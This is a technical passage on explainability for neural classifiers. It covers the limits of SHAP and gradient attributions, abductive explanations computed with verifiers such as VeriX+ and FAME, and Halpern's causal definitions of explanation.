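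A model that uses only one pixel shows why the result holds. The other pixels get 0, so the summation property fixes this pixel's score as the output on the picture minus the output on the baseline. If the pixel's value is 0.8 and the baseline is 0, two models that both output 0.7 at 0.8 and 0.2 at 0 give the pixel the same score, 0.5. But the first model's output may be rising at 0.8 while the second's is falling, and no rule based only on the score can distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues can combine any behaviour near the picture with any score by adjusting the model's line segments outside an interval around the pixel's value.

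Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed probabilities of choosing correctly under each of the two candidate kinds of model. For any rule based on the scores, specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity. If a rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model of one kind, its guarantee for the other kind is therefore at most 20%, which is no better than ignoring the scores and tossing a coin that picks the first kind 80% of the time.

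Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that this does not follow in general, but it is a worst-case result, and scores may still be informative about a particular network. They also studied the average case, using simple models of the form axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random. For suitable baselines, the sign of the score at x = 1 differed from the sign of the slope in more than a quarter of cases.

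Pixel scores can still be reliable in simpler cases. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. For a small enough change to the input, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients may fail to show this, because their scores also depend on the model's behaviour at a baseline far from the input.

A user who can run the model can instead change the pixels and measure how the output changes. This works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray. With a suitable limit, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%, with over 90% probability of detecting such an effect and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels,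 so this approach is better suited to testing a suspicion about a few pixels than to testing a whole image.

### Experiments with trained networks

To test whether real networks are easier to explain than the ones in the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets. Five of the data sets were tables, and three were image collections: handwritten digits, items of clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For 20 test examples per network, they shifted one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the scores predicted the better direction to shift the feature, and whether they identified the features the output was most sensitive to.

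SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, all five methods were close to random guessing.

The results on tabular data support the theorem better than the results on images do. The gradient does not have the summation property, so its failure on images must have another cause, which may also have affected SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The image test used a sample of ten single pixels per picture, even though the SHAP scores came from masking groups of pixels. The experiment does not show how well the scores identify regions, which is what people usually look for in a heat map.

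### Irrelevant features with the highest scores

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare scores with the relevance of features to the label. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the label for every permitted value of the others. An irrelevant feature is never needed to keep or change the label. Their value function v(S) is the average output over all combinations of values for the features outside S, weighted equally.

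One of their examples has four features, here called p, q, r and s. The label is 1 if s is 1 and exactly two of p, q and r are 1, and 0 otherwise. The input has all four at 1, so its label is 0. Changing s would not change the label, because p, q and r are all 1, so s is irrelevant. But the Shapley values are about −0.12 for each of p, q and r, and 0.17 for s, so the irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value.

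The label can be 1 only if s is 1, so learning that s is 1 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. The formula correctly captures this effect on the average over all inputs, but the score does not measure how much s matters for this label.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four upwards, but they do not show how common these functions are. For four features, their lower bound on the number of functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one is one out of 65,536. They call their bounds fairly loose, so the true number may be much higher, but little about trained networks can be concluded from the proof.

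### Changing the value function

The same two researchers and a co-author later defended Shapley's formula and blamed the value function in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). Their example has two features. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is −1/2 if the second is 0 and 3/2 if the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), fixing the first feature guarantees the output of 1, so the second is irrelevant. If the value function is the average output, the first feature raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1 when it is fixed first and lowers it from 5/4 to 1 when it is fixed second. These contributions cancel, so the first feature scores 0, while the irrelevant second feature scores 1/4.

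Others had already debated the value function for different reasons. Sarpong and Commey say it is often the most consequential choice in Shapley methods, and they describe two main options. An interventional value function sets the missing features without regard to the known ones. It suits questions about how the model works, but it can evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs. A conditional value function averages over likely values of the missing features, given the known ones. It suits questions about what the known features predict, but it can confuse association with causation. *Null importance* (2026) concludes that even the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on this choice.

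Létoffé and colleagues propose a different kind of value function: v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the label and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The scores also no longer depend on which numbers stand for the classes. In the four-pixel example, the minimal sets that guarantee the label are {c, d} and {a, b, c}, and the scores are:

| Value function | a | b | c | d |
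|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output with the other pixels at 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Average output over all values of the other pixels | 1/12 | 1/12 | 3/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 if the set guarantees the label, otherwise 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 7/12 | 1/4 |

The new value function separates d from a and b, while averaging over the missing pixels does not. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also builds scores on formal explanations, and uses the Banzhaf index, which gives every set the same weight, as an alternative to Shapley's formula.

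Computing the new scores is NP-hard even for certain logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. This means that no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that any score that reliably separates relevant from irrelevant features must also be hard to compute, because deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for very simple classifiers.

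A repair that needs less computation keeps the averages but replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the original prediction and 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on every possible input of six small decision trees. The SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 inputs, and the modified tool never did. But the change does not affect the ranking when a classifier has only two labels, so it does not help with the example of p, q, r and s.

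*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the criticism from yes-or-no functions to models with continuous inputs and outputs. It also describes nuSHAP, a tool that approximates the new scores by checking guarantees only against a sample of inputs. The paper compares nuSHAP's five highest-ranked features with SHAP's, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 when the lists share nothing. It reports "essentially no correlation". The mean was 0.00 on 20 pictures of handwritten digits, but the description is too strong for the smaller data sets, such as a collection of iris flowers with four features, where the mean was 0.84.

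That zero shows that the two tools choose different pixels, but the measure counts a neighbouring pixel as a complete miss. It also does not show that nuSHAP is right, because nuSHAP's guarantee covers only the sampled pictures. A set of pixels passes its check if no sampled picture with the same values at those pixels has a different label, so a set passes trivially when no sampled picture has those values.

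Even exact scores omit some of the information used to compute them. Computing the score for d requires first finding which sets of pixels guarantee the label, but the resulting score of 1/4 does not show that d needs c to guarantee it.

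## Pixels that guarantee the label whatever the others show

An abductive explanation is a set of pixels that together guarantee the label, so it can show a joint effect that the score of pixel d hides. Software can prove that such a guarantee holds for small neural networks. But a set that guarantees the label against every possible change to the other pixels usually includes most of the image. Recent tools therefore guarantee the label only against nearly invisible changes.

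### From prime implicants to pixels

Let v be the picture to explain, with pixel values v_1 to v_n, and let κ be the function that assigns labels. A set X of pixels guarantees the label if

for every picture x: if x_i = v_i for all pixels i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

X is an abductive explanation if it meets this condition and no proper subset of it does. "Every picture" means every combination of permitted pixel values, so the contexts include random noise and photographs of other objects.

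The definition comes from the theory of logical formulas. An implicant of a formula is a list of conditions on its variables that together make the formula true, and it is prime if every condition on the list is needed. The formula of the four-pixel classifier, (a and b and not d) or (c and d), has three prime implicants. Two are the halves of the formula. The third is "a and b and c", which guarantees the label whatever the value of d, because the second half of the formula is true if d is 1 and the first half is true if d is 0.

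*A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) points out that a prime implicant is a property of the whole classifier, whereas an abductive explanation must also be true of the input. In the picture 1111, d is 1, so "a and b and not d" is false, which leaves the two abductive explanations already mentioned, {c, d} and {a, b, c}.

In *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) trace the idea to Shih, Choi and Darwiche, who in 2018 used prime implicants to explain Bayesian network classifiers, which are built from conditional probabilities. Their method first converts the classifier into a decision diagram that represents all its prime implicants. The diagram is exponentially large in the worst case. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) avoided the conversion by computing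 one explanation at a time with a general-purpose solver, and applied this to neural networks. Such an explanation is also called a "PI-explanation" or a "sufficient reason".

### The deletion algorithm

The method of Ignatiev and colleagues starts with all pixels fixed at their original values and goes through them one by one. At each step it frees a pixel, letting it take any permitted value, and checks whether the remaining fixed pixels still guarantee the label. If they do, the pixel stays free. Otherwise the method permanently fixes it at its original value.

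The result depends on the order, as two runs on the four-pixel example show:

| Step | Order a, b, c, d | Order d, a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | free a: {b, c, d} guarantees the label | free d: {a, b, c} guarantees the label |
| 2 | free b: {c, d} guarantees the label | keep a: 0110 is negative |
| 3 | keep c: 0001 is negative | keep b: 1010 is negative |
| 4 | keep d: 0010 is negative | keep c: 1101 is negative |
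| Result | {c, d} | {a, b, c} |

The algorithm returns {a, b, c} whenever d comes before both a and b, which happens in 8 of the 24 possible orders. In the other 16 it returns {c, d}. Both answers are correct, and a user who sees only one will not know that the other exists.

One pass is enough because fixing more pixels can never destroy a guarantee. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) also uses this fact. If the label is not guaranteed when one pixel is free and many others are fixed, it cannot become guaranteed when fewer of those others are fixed. This holds even for the four-pixel classifier, where revealing d can change the label obtained with a and b, because {a, b} never guaranteed that label.

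With four pixels, one can check each step by listing the inputs. For a neural network, a solver searches for a counterexample, a picture that agrees with the original on the fixed pixels but has a different label. If the solver proves there is none, the pixel stays free. Ignatiev and colleagues translate the network into linear equations and inequalities that a solver can handle. The only difficult part is the ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, t) for a weighted sum t. They write t = y − s, where neither y nor s is negative, and add a 0-or-1 switch that forces y to be 0 in one setting and s to be 0 in the other, so y equals the unit's output. A network with k such units has up to 2^k combinations of switch settings. Solvers can rule out many of them at once, but the time they need can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

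### Why full guarantees take up most of the image

Ignatiev and colleagues tried the algorithm on pictures of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. Their networks had a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units and distinguished only two digits, such as 1 and 3. The average explanation still contained 63.92% of the pixels, or about 500, and took about 53 seconds to compute.

The order visibly affected the result here too. Starting from the top left corner, the algorithm freed the top of the picture and kept the bottom. Ignatiev and colleagues call this result logically correct but admit that it gives no reasonable hint of why the picture received its label. Results looked more sensible when they first freed the pixels far from the centre or the dark ones. However, none of the explanations they show for a 1 follows the shape of the digit. The strokes of a 3 can cover those of a 1, so some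 of the dark pixels beside the 1 must stay fixed so that no one can draw the rest of a 3.

The explanations are large because the guarantee covers every possible combination of values for the free pixels, including the worst one. Suppose the winning score leads by 10, changing one pixel across its full range can reduce the lead by 0.05, and these reductions add up, as they do in a linear model. Then about 200 free pixels can cancel the lead, so almost 600 of the 784 must stay fixed, even if no single pixel matters much.

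This requirement is even harder to meet for photographs. In the earlier example of a black sheep labelled "cow", the sheep's pixels would have to guarantee that label whatever the other pixels showed, even if they showed a goldfish filling the remaining space or a pattern designed to change the network's answer. A network that classifies ordinary photographs well can easily change its label in such cases, and then the explanation has to include background pixels too.

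Ruling out impossible inputs would help. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) does this by requiring the guarantee only for inputs that satisfy known constraints. In a table of personal data, a constraint could exclude people younger than their children. Constraints that separate possible photographs from impossible ones are much harder to write down.

Other researchers have kept the full guarantee and tried to compute the explanations faster. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) first calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. If the lowest possible score for the label is above the highest possible score for every other class, the pixel can be freed without a solver. For a digit network with six layers of eight units, this reduced the average time per picture from about 459 to 126 seconds.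 *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) splits the range of an input into parts, so that the network is simpler within each part. This saved up to 40% of the time on deeper networks but often took longer on small ones. Neither method makes the explanations smaller, because both keep the same definition of an explanation.

### Guarantees against small changes

A different way out is to weaken the claim. Instead of allowing any value, a distance-restricted explanation allows each free pixel to move by at most a small amount ε:

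for every picture x with |x_i − v_i| ≤ ε for all i: if x_i = v_i for all pixels i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

This turns the question into one about robustness, a classifier's ability to keep its label when the image changes slightly. An adversarial example is a slightly altered image that receives a different label. A set X satisfies the condition exactly when no adversarial example within distance ε leaves all the pixels in X unchanged. Researchers had already built verifiers, programs that prove or refute a network's robustness, and could now use them to compute explanations.

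The explanations also become smaller. In the calculation above, a pixel that can move by 0.05 of its range can reduce the lead by only 0.0025. Cancelling a lead of 10 would take about 4,000 such pixels, and the picture has only 784. All 784 can be free, so the explanation is the empty set.

When changes are restricted to size ε, an empty explanation means only that no allowed change can alter the label. The label may still depend on the picture. In the four-pixel classifier, for example, each pixel is either 0 or 1, so any ε below 1 permits no change, and the empty set counts as an explanation of every label.

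*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses an ε of 0.05 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, these are about 13 and fewer than 3 of the 255 steps in brightness. Under such a limit, a white stroke stays nearly white and a traffic sign stays clearly visible. The certificate therefore does not apply if someone removes the sign, covers it or moves it to another background. In the sheep example, it could show that small changes outside a certain region cannot affect the label "cow", but not whether the label would stay the same without the black sheep.

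The size of a distance-restricted explanation is also hard to interpret without knowing ε. Any set that guarantees the label for one ε also guarantees it for every smaller ε, so a tool can report smaller explanations only because it permits smaller changes.

### Testing pixels with a verifier

The simplest tools run the deletion algorithm with a verifier as the test, freeing one pixel at a time. VeriX+, published in 2024, saves time by testing pixels in groups. As Boumazouza and colleagues describe it, the tool splits the untested pixels in half and uses the verifier to check whether it can free a whole half. If it can, one query is enough for all the pixels in that half. If not, the tool splits the half again, down to single pixels where necessary. The result is the same as testing one pixel at a time, but with fewer queries.

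VeriX+ still has to choose an order for the pixels, which affects both the size of the explanation and the running time. Boumazouza and colleagues call this circular, because choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. VeriX+ is also limited by its exact verifier, Marabou, which does not scale to large networks and cannot use graphics processors.

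Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, speed up the individual queries by replacing the network with a smaller one, a step called abstraction. They merge units that behave similarly and track the error this could cause, so that for each class the small network returns a range that always contains the original network's score. If the label's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest possible score, the guarantee also holds for the original network.

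If the ranges overlap, the result from the small network is inconclusive. The algorithm takes a counterexample from the small network and runs it through the original one. If the label changes, the pixel must stay fixed. If the label stays the same, the overlap may come from the merging alone, so the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries again with a slightly larger network, a step called refinement.

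Bassan and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a network that has three inputs and three hidden units. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46, so the label is class 2. Free inputs can take any value from 0 to 1.

| Inputs kept fixed | Hidden units merged | Range for class 1 | Range for class 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| second and third | none | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | guaranteed |
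| second and third | all three | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | guaranteed |
| third only | all three | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| third only | first two | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | guaranteed |

With all the units merged, the algorithm can free the first input but not the second. After one refinement, it can free the second too, without analysing the full network.

On small networks for digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs, this reduced the average computing time by 41%, 36% and 56%. The traffic-sign explanations still took almost three hours each (10,235 seconds, compared with 23,504 for the standard method). Under a time limit, the paper also reports much smaller explanations, such as 204 pixels instead of 409 for digits, because the slower method is stopped while many pixels are still untested. Without a limit, the two methods reach the same explanation.

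Bassan and colleagues also checked two faster methods that rely on sampling, Anchors and SIS. Anchors produced sets that guaranteed the label for 25% of the digits, 3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 17% of the traffic signs. SIS did so for 22%, 0% and 6%. Both methods aim for sets that are nearly sufficient, so they did not necessarily miss their own targets, but users can't rely on their output to guarantee the label.

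### Freeing pixels in batches

FAME, the tool of Boumazouza and colleagues, frees many pixels in one step, so it needs no fixed order. Testing each pixel separately is not enough to choose them, because pixels that can each be freed alone may not be safe to free together. In the four-pixel example, a can be freed alone because {b, c, d} guarantees the label, and d can be freed alone because {a, b, c} does. Freeing both leaves {b, c}, which does not guarantee the label because 0110 is negative.

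FAME solves this with linear bounds. For each rival class, it computes a linear formula that is never below the rival's score minus the actual label's score, for any permitted picture. As long as the formula stays at or below 0, the rival's score cannot exceed the label's. The margin for each rival is how far the formula's value on the original picture is below 0. FAME then calculates the most that each pixel's permitted changes can add to the formula. Because the formula is linear, these amounts add up, so FAME can free a whole set of pixels if their total stays within the margin for every rival.

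Freeing as many pixels as possible is then a packing problem. An exact solution can take very long when there are several rivals, so FAME uses a greedy rule. It repeatedly frees the pixel whose largest cost, as a share of the budget, is lowest. In an example from the paper, two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20, and three pixels have these costs:

| Pixel | Cost for rival 1 | Cost for rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
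|---|---|---|---|
| first | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| second | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| third | 3 | 3 | 30% |

The rule frees the third pixel and then the first, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing the second pixel would raise the total for rival 1 to 12, above its budget, so that pixel stays fixed.

The bounds are loose when many pixels can change at once. FAME therefore first computes them for changes to only a limited number of pixels, frees a batch no larger than that number, and recomputes the bounds with those pixels free. It repeats this until it finds no more pixels to free, then tests the remaining pixels one at a time with the same kind of bounds. The final set guarantees the label but may still contain pixels that an exact verifier could free. A user can remove these by running VeriX+ on the result.

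Boumazouza and colleagues compared the tools on four networks, using those pictures out of 100 per collection whose labels were not already robust. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time in seconds:

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280.16 in 13.87 s | 225.14 in 8.78 s | 224.41 in 13.72 s |
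| Digits, convolutional | 159.78 in 56.72 s | 122.09 in 5.60 s | 113.53 in 33.75 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313.42 in 56.18 s | 332.74 in 5.26 s | 332.66 in 9.26 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338.28 in 185.03 s | 322.42 in 7.42 s | 322.42 in 138.12 s |

The paper's claim that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations than VeriX+ holds for three networks. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations were about 6% larger, even after the final run of VeriX+. Both tools return minimal sets in that comparison, and minimal sets can differ in size, as the four-pixel example shows.

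The most impressive speed-up, from 185.03 seconds with VeriX+ to 7.42 with FAME, is not a like-for-like comparison, because VeriX+ also proved that no pixel could be removed and FAME alone does not. With that proof included, FAME took 138.12 seconds, about a quarter less than VeriX+. The sets from the faster run were just as small on average, but the user would not have known this without the longer run.

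All four networks are tiny. The fully connected ones have two hidden layers of 10 units each, so the one for digits has about 8,000 coefficients. The convolutional ones have two convolutional layers with four feature maps each and a hidden layer of 20 units. The traffic-sign networks distinguish only the 10 most frequent of 43 kinds of sign, and the fully connected one labels 85.93% of images correctly.

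Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a larger network, ResNet-2B, which has five convolutional layers and classifies CIFAR-10 pictures of 1,024 pixels. They set ε to 2/255, or two steps in brightness. The network's training had included adversarial examples of that size, which tends to make a network more robust. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed only 5.53 pixels on average, but repeated rounds freed 476.38 in about 32 minutes per picture on a powerful graphics processor. The complete procedure adds a last step that can only free more pixels, yet the paper reports a lower average for it, 240.84 "across the full dataset", so the two averages probably cover different pictures. If the lower figure is right, the average explanation contains more than three quarters of the picture, even though the guarantee covers only changes too small to notice.

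### How hard it is to recognise an abductive explanation

Faster verifiers help in practice, but there are limits on what any algorithm can do in the worst case. Whether a given set of pixels is an abductive explanation is a yes-or-no question, and complexity theory classifies such questions by how easy it is to check evidence for the answer. A question is in the class NP if short, quickly checkable evidence exists whenever the answer is yes, and in co-NP if such evidence exists whenever the answer is no.

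An abductive explanation is a set of pixels that guarantees the label and contains no unnecessary pixel. Checking the guarantee is in co-NP, because one picture with the same values at those pixels but a different label disproves it. Checking that every pixel is needed is in NP, because it can be proved by giving, for each pixel, a picture that matches the rest of the set but has a different label. Checking both conditions is therefore in D^P, the class of problems that combine an NP condition with a co-NP condition.

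Izza and Marques-Silva prove that recognising an abductive explanation of a random forest is D^P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class D^P. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the label. They start from a formula that joins n terms with "or", for which recognising a prime implicant was already known to be D^P-complete. For each term, they build a tree that votes positive when the term is true, then they add n − 1 trees that always vote positive. The positive label needs n of the 2n − 1 votes, so it wins exactly when at least one term is true. The four-pixel formula has two terms, so it becomes a forest of three trees.

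*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* gives a different answer, co-NP-completeness. In its proof, the evidence that a set is not an explanation is either a context in which the label changes or a smaller set that also guarantees the label. A context is quick to check, but a smaller set is quick to check only if the contexts are explicitly listed, so that one can try the set in each of them. An abductive explanation has to hold for all combinations of pixel values, and there are 2^n of these even if every pixel is either black or white.

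The argument therefore supports membership in co-NP for a listed set of contexts, but not for abductive explanations. The co-NP claim covers random forests, among other classifiers. If the claim were true for random forests, the theorem of Izza and Marques-Silva would imply that NP and co-NP are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

The D^P result extends to ReLU networks on images whose pixels are 0 or 1, since a single unit can replace each tree. For example, max(0, a + b − d − 1) is 1 if a and b are 1 and d is 0, and 0 otherwise. Adding max(0, c + d − 1) gives a network whose output is above 0 exactly when the four-pixel label is positive.

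Finding an explanation with the fewest possible pixels is harder still. Ignatiev and colleagues place this problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, above NP and co-NP. Their solvers did not find a smallest explanation for any digit within an hour.

These results describe the worst case and do not predict how long a typical picture will take. Izza and Marques-Silva usually needed only a fraction of a second to compute an abductive explanation for random forests of realistic size. Their forests classified tabular data with far fewer features than a photograph has pixels.

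## Cause and explanation in Halpern's theory of actual causality

Abductive explanations usually cover most of the image because they must hold for every combination of values of the other pixels. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality, which defines what caused a particular event, leads to a more flexible definition of explanation. The person asking for an explanation chooses the contexts in which it must hold, and the explanation must include at least part of a cause. Under the usual assumptions about images, the causal requirement often adds nothing, so the main advantage is the ability to choose the contexts.

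### Equations, contexts and interventions

The theory uses variables and equations to describe a situation. *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) gives the example of a forest fire. The variable L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if not, D is 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and F is 1 if the forest burns. If either event is enough to start a fire, the equation is F = max(L, D). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is F = min(L, D).

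L, D and F are endogenous variables, meaning the model determines their values. Exogenous variables stand for outside influences, such as the weather and the arsonist's motives. A context, u, gives every exogenous variable a value. If no variable influences itself through a chain of equations, the context determines the value of every endogenous variable. The notation (M, u) ⊨ φ means that the statement φ is true in model M in context u.

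An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value. To evaluate [L ← 0], one replaces the equation for L with L = 0, keeps the other equations and recalculates. Thus (M, u) ⊨ [L ← 0](F = 1) means that the forest would have burned even without lightning. Intervening on a variable does not change its causes, so setting F to 0 leaves L as it was.

### Actual causes

Courts often use the but-for test, by which a match caused a fire if there would have been no fire but for the match. The test breaks down when two people drop matches and either match is enough, because neither match passes. Halpern's definition, which modifies two earlier ones by Halpern and Pearl, extends the test. The facts X = x, where X can be one variable or several, are an actual cause of the outcome φ in (M, u) if they meet three conditions:

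| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| AC1 | (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ | The facts and the outcome are both true. |
| AC2 | There are values x′ and a set W of other variables such that (M, u) ⊨ W = w and (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ | Changing X would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values. |
| AC3 | No strict subset of X satisfies AC2 | The cause contains nothing superfluous. |

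Chockler and Halpern illustrate their definitions with three arsonists in a dry forest. The variables m1, m2 and m3 record who drops a match, and the context also determines how many matches it takes to burn the forest down.

| Context | Matches needed | Who drops one | Actual causes of the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | one | 1 and 2 | m1 = 1 and m2 = 1 together |
| u2 | one | all three | all three together |
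| u3 | two | 1 and 3 | m1 = 1 alone, and m3 = 1 alone |

In u1, changing m1 to 0 does not prevent the fire, because the other match is enough. Changing both m1 and m2 to 0 prevents it, so the two matches form one joint cause. In u3, the fire requires both matches, so each is a cause by itself.

None of these verdicts depends on holding other variables fixed. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, shows why AC2 allows it with a well-known example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so otherwise. If ST and BT record who throws, SH and BH whose rock hits, and BS whether the bottle shatters, the equations are:

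- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. If ST is 0, then BH becomes 1 and the bottle still shatters. But Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle, so AC2 allows us to hold BH at 0 while setting ST to 0. The bottle then survives, which makes Suzy's throw a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, since Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not Billy throws.

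### Sufficient causes and explanations

An actual cause concerns one context. A sufficient cause must also bring about the outcome in all the others. The facts X = x are a sufficient cause of φ in (M, u) if they meet these conditions:

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| SC1 | (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ | The facts and the outcome are both true. |
| SC2 | For some variable X_i in X and some facts Y = y, possibly none, X_i = x_i and Y = y together are an actual cause of φ in (M, u) | At least one of the facts is part of an actual cause. |
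| SC3 | (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x] φ for every context u′ | Setting X to x produces the outcome in every context. |
| SC4 | No strict subset of X satisfies SC1, SC2 and SC3 | No fact is superfluous. |

Chockler and Halpern give m1 = 1 and m2 = 1 together as a sufficient cause of the fire in u1 and u2. The pair satisfies SC1 to SC3 in both contexts. It is an actual cause in u1 and part of one in u2, and the forest burns in all three contexts if arsonists 1 and 2 both drop matches. In u3 the pair fails SC1 because arsonist 2 doesn't drop a match.

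However, the pair fails SC4 if these are the only contexts. The forest burns in all three, and an extra match cannot prevent that, so m1 = 1 alone also passes SC3. The example works with a fourth context, u4, in which starting a fire takes two matches and nobody drops any. Setting only m1 or only m2 to 1 does not start a fire in u4, but setting both does.

An explanation is relative to a set K of contexts, which represents what the person asking considers possible. The facts X = x explain φ relative to K if they meet these conditions:

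| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| EX1(a) | SC2 holds in every context u in K with (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ | Wherever the facts and the outcome are both true, at least one of the facts is part of an actual cause. |
| EX1(b) | (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x] φ for every u in K | Setting X to x produces the outcome in every context in K. |
| EX2 | No strict subset of X satisfies EX1 | No fact is superfluous. |
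| EX3 | (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ for some u in K | The person considers it possible that the facts and the outcome are both true. |

If K contains u1 to u4, the matches of arsonists 1 and 2 together explain the fire. Someone who knows that one match was enough considers only u1 and u2 possible, and for that person m1 = 1 is an explanation by itself.

EX1(b) weakens SC3, which must hold in every context. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) connects this weakening with Halpern's suggestion that SC3 may be too strong if it must hold even in unlikely contexts.

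Causes and explanations can come apart in both directions. In the forest with lightning and one arsonist, suppose that both events happened and that K contains all four combinations of L and D:

| What a fire takes | Actual causes | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| lightning or a match | both together | each alone |
| lightning and a match | each alone | both together |

This is why SC2 and EX1(a) let one add further facts to complete a cause. In the top row, lightning alone explains the fire, although it is only half of the actual cause.

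Whether something counts as an explanation also depends on what the person already knows. If a fire requires both lightning and a match, and the person knows that lightning struck, the match alone is an explanation, and adding the lightning would violate EX2. Halpern calls the match a trivial explanation because the person can infer it from seeing the fire. An optional condition, EX4, excludes trivial explanations.

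### A classifier as a causal model

Chockler and Halpern apply the theory to images by treating a classifier as a causal network of depth two. The exogenous variables set the pixels, and the pixels set the label. The label's equation is the classifier and can depend on every pixel, but no pixel's equation includes another pixel. Each context therefore corresponds to a complete image. To test whether some pixels are sufficient, one sets them to their original values in every image in K, so the images affect the test only through their remaining pixels.

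Chockler and Halpern's Theorem 1 shows that the causal clause SC2 is redundant in such a network. It makes five assumptions, which for an image classifier are:

- (a) The pixels are causally independent, meaning that setting some of them does not change the others.
- (b) Every combination of pixel values occurs in some context.
- (c) The label depends directly on nothing but the pixels.
- (d) Some combination of pixel values gives a different label.
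- (e) The proposed explanation consists of pixels.

Under these assumptions, a set of pixels X with its original values is a sufficient cause of the label if and only if it satisfies SC1, SC3 and SC4. Assumption (d) excludes only classifiers that give every image the same label.

The proof constructs an actual cause that shares a pixel with X:

1. By (d), some images have a different label. Choose one that differs from the original in a minimal set of pixels, Y, so that changing only some of the pixels in Y would not be enough.
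2. Y must contain a pixel from X. Otherwise the new image would have the original values at all the pixels in X, and SC3 would guarantee the original label.
3. Y is an actual cause. Changing it changes the label, which gives AC2. Changing less than Y does not, and holding other pixels at their actual values makes no difference, because by (a) they keep those values anyway. This gives AC3.
4. X therefore contains part of an actual cause, as SC2 requires.

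In the four-pixel example, the label is positive if (a and b and not d) or (c and d). The minimal changes to 1111 that make the label negative are to c, to a and d, or to b and d, so {c}, {a, d} and {b, d} are the actual causes of the positive label. Each of the two abductive explanations, {c, d} and {a, b, c}, shares at least one pixel with every cause.

SC1, SC3 and SC4 together are the definition of an abductive explanation in different notation. If K contains every possible image, Halpern's explanations are exactly the abductive ones. Getting smaller explanations requires a smaller K.

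Chockler and Halpern write that under the assumptions of Theorem 1, the causal clause, EX1(a), can also be dropped from the definition of explanation. This is correct if K contains every image, but it can fail for a smaller K, because the image constructed in the proof may lie outside K.

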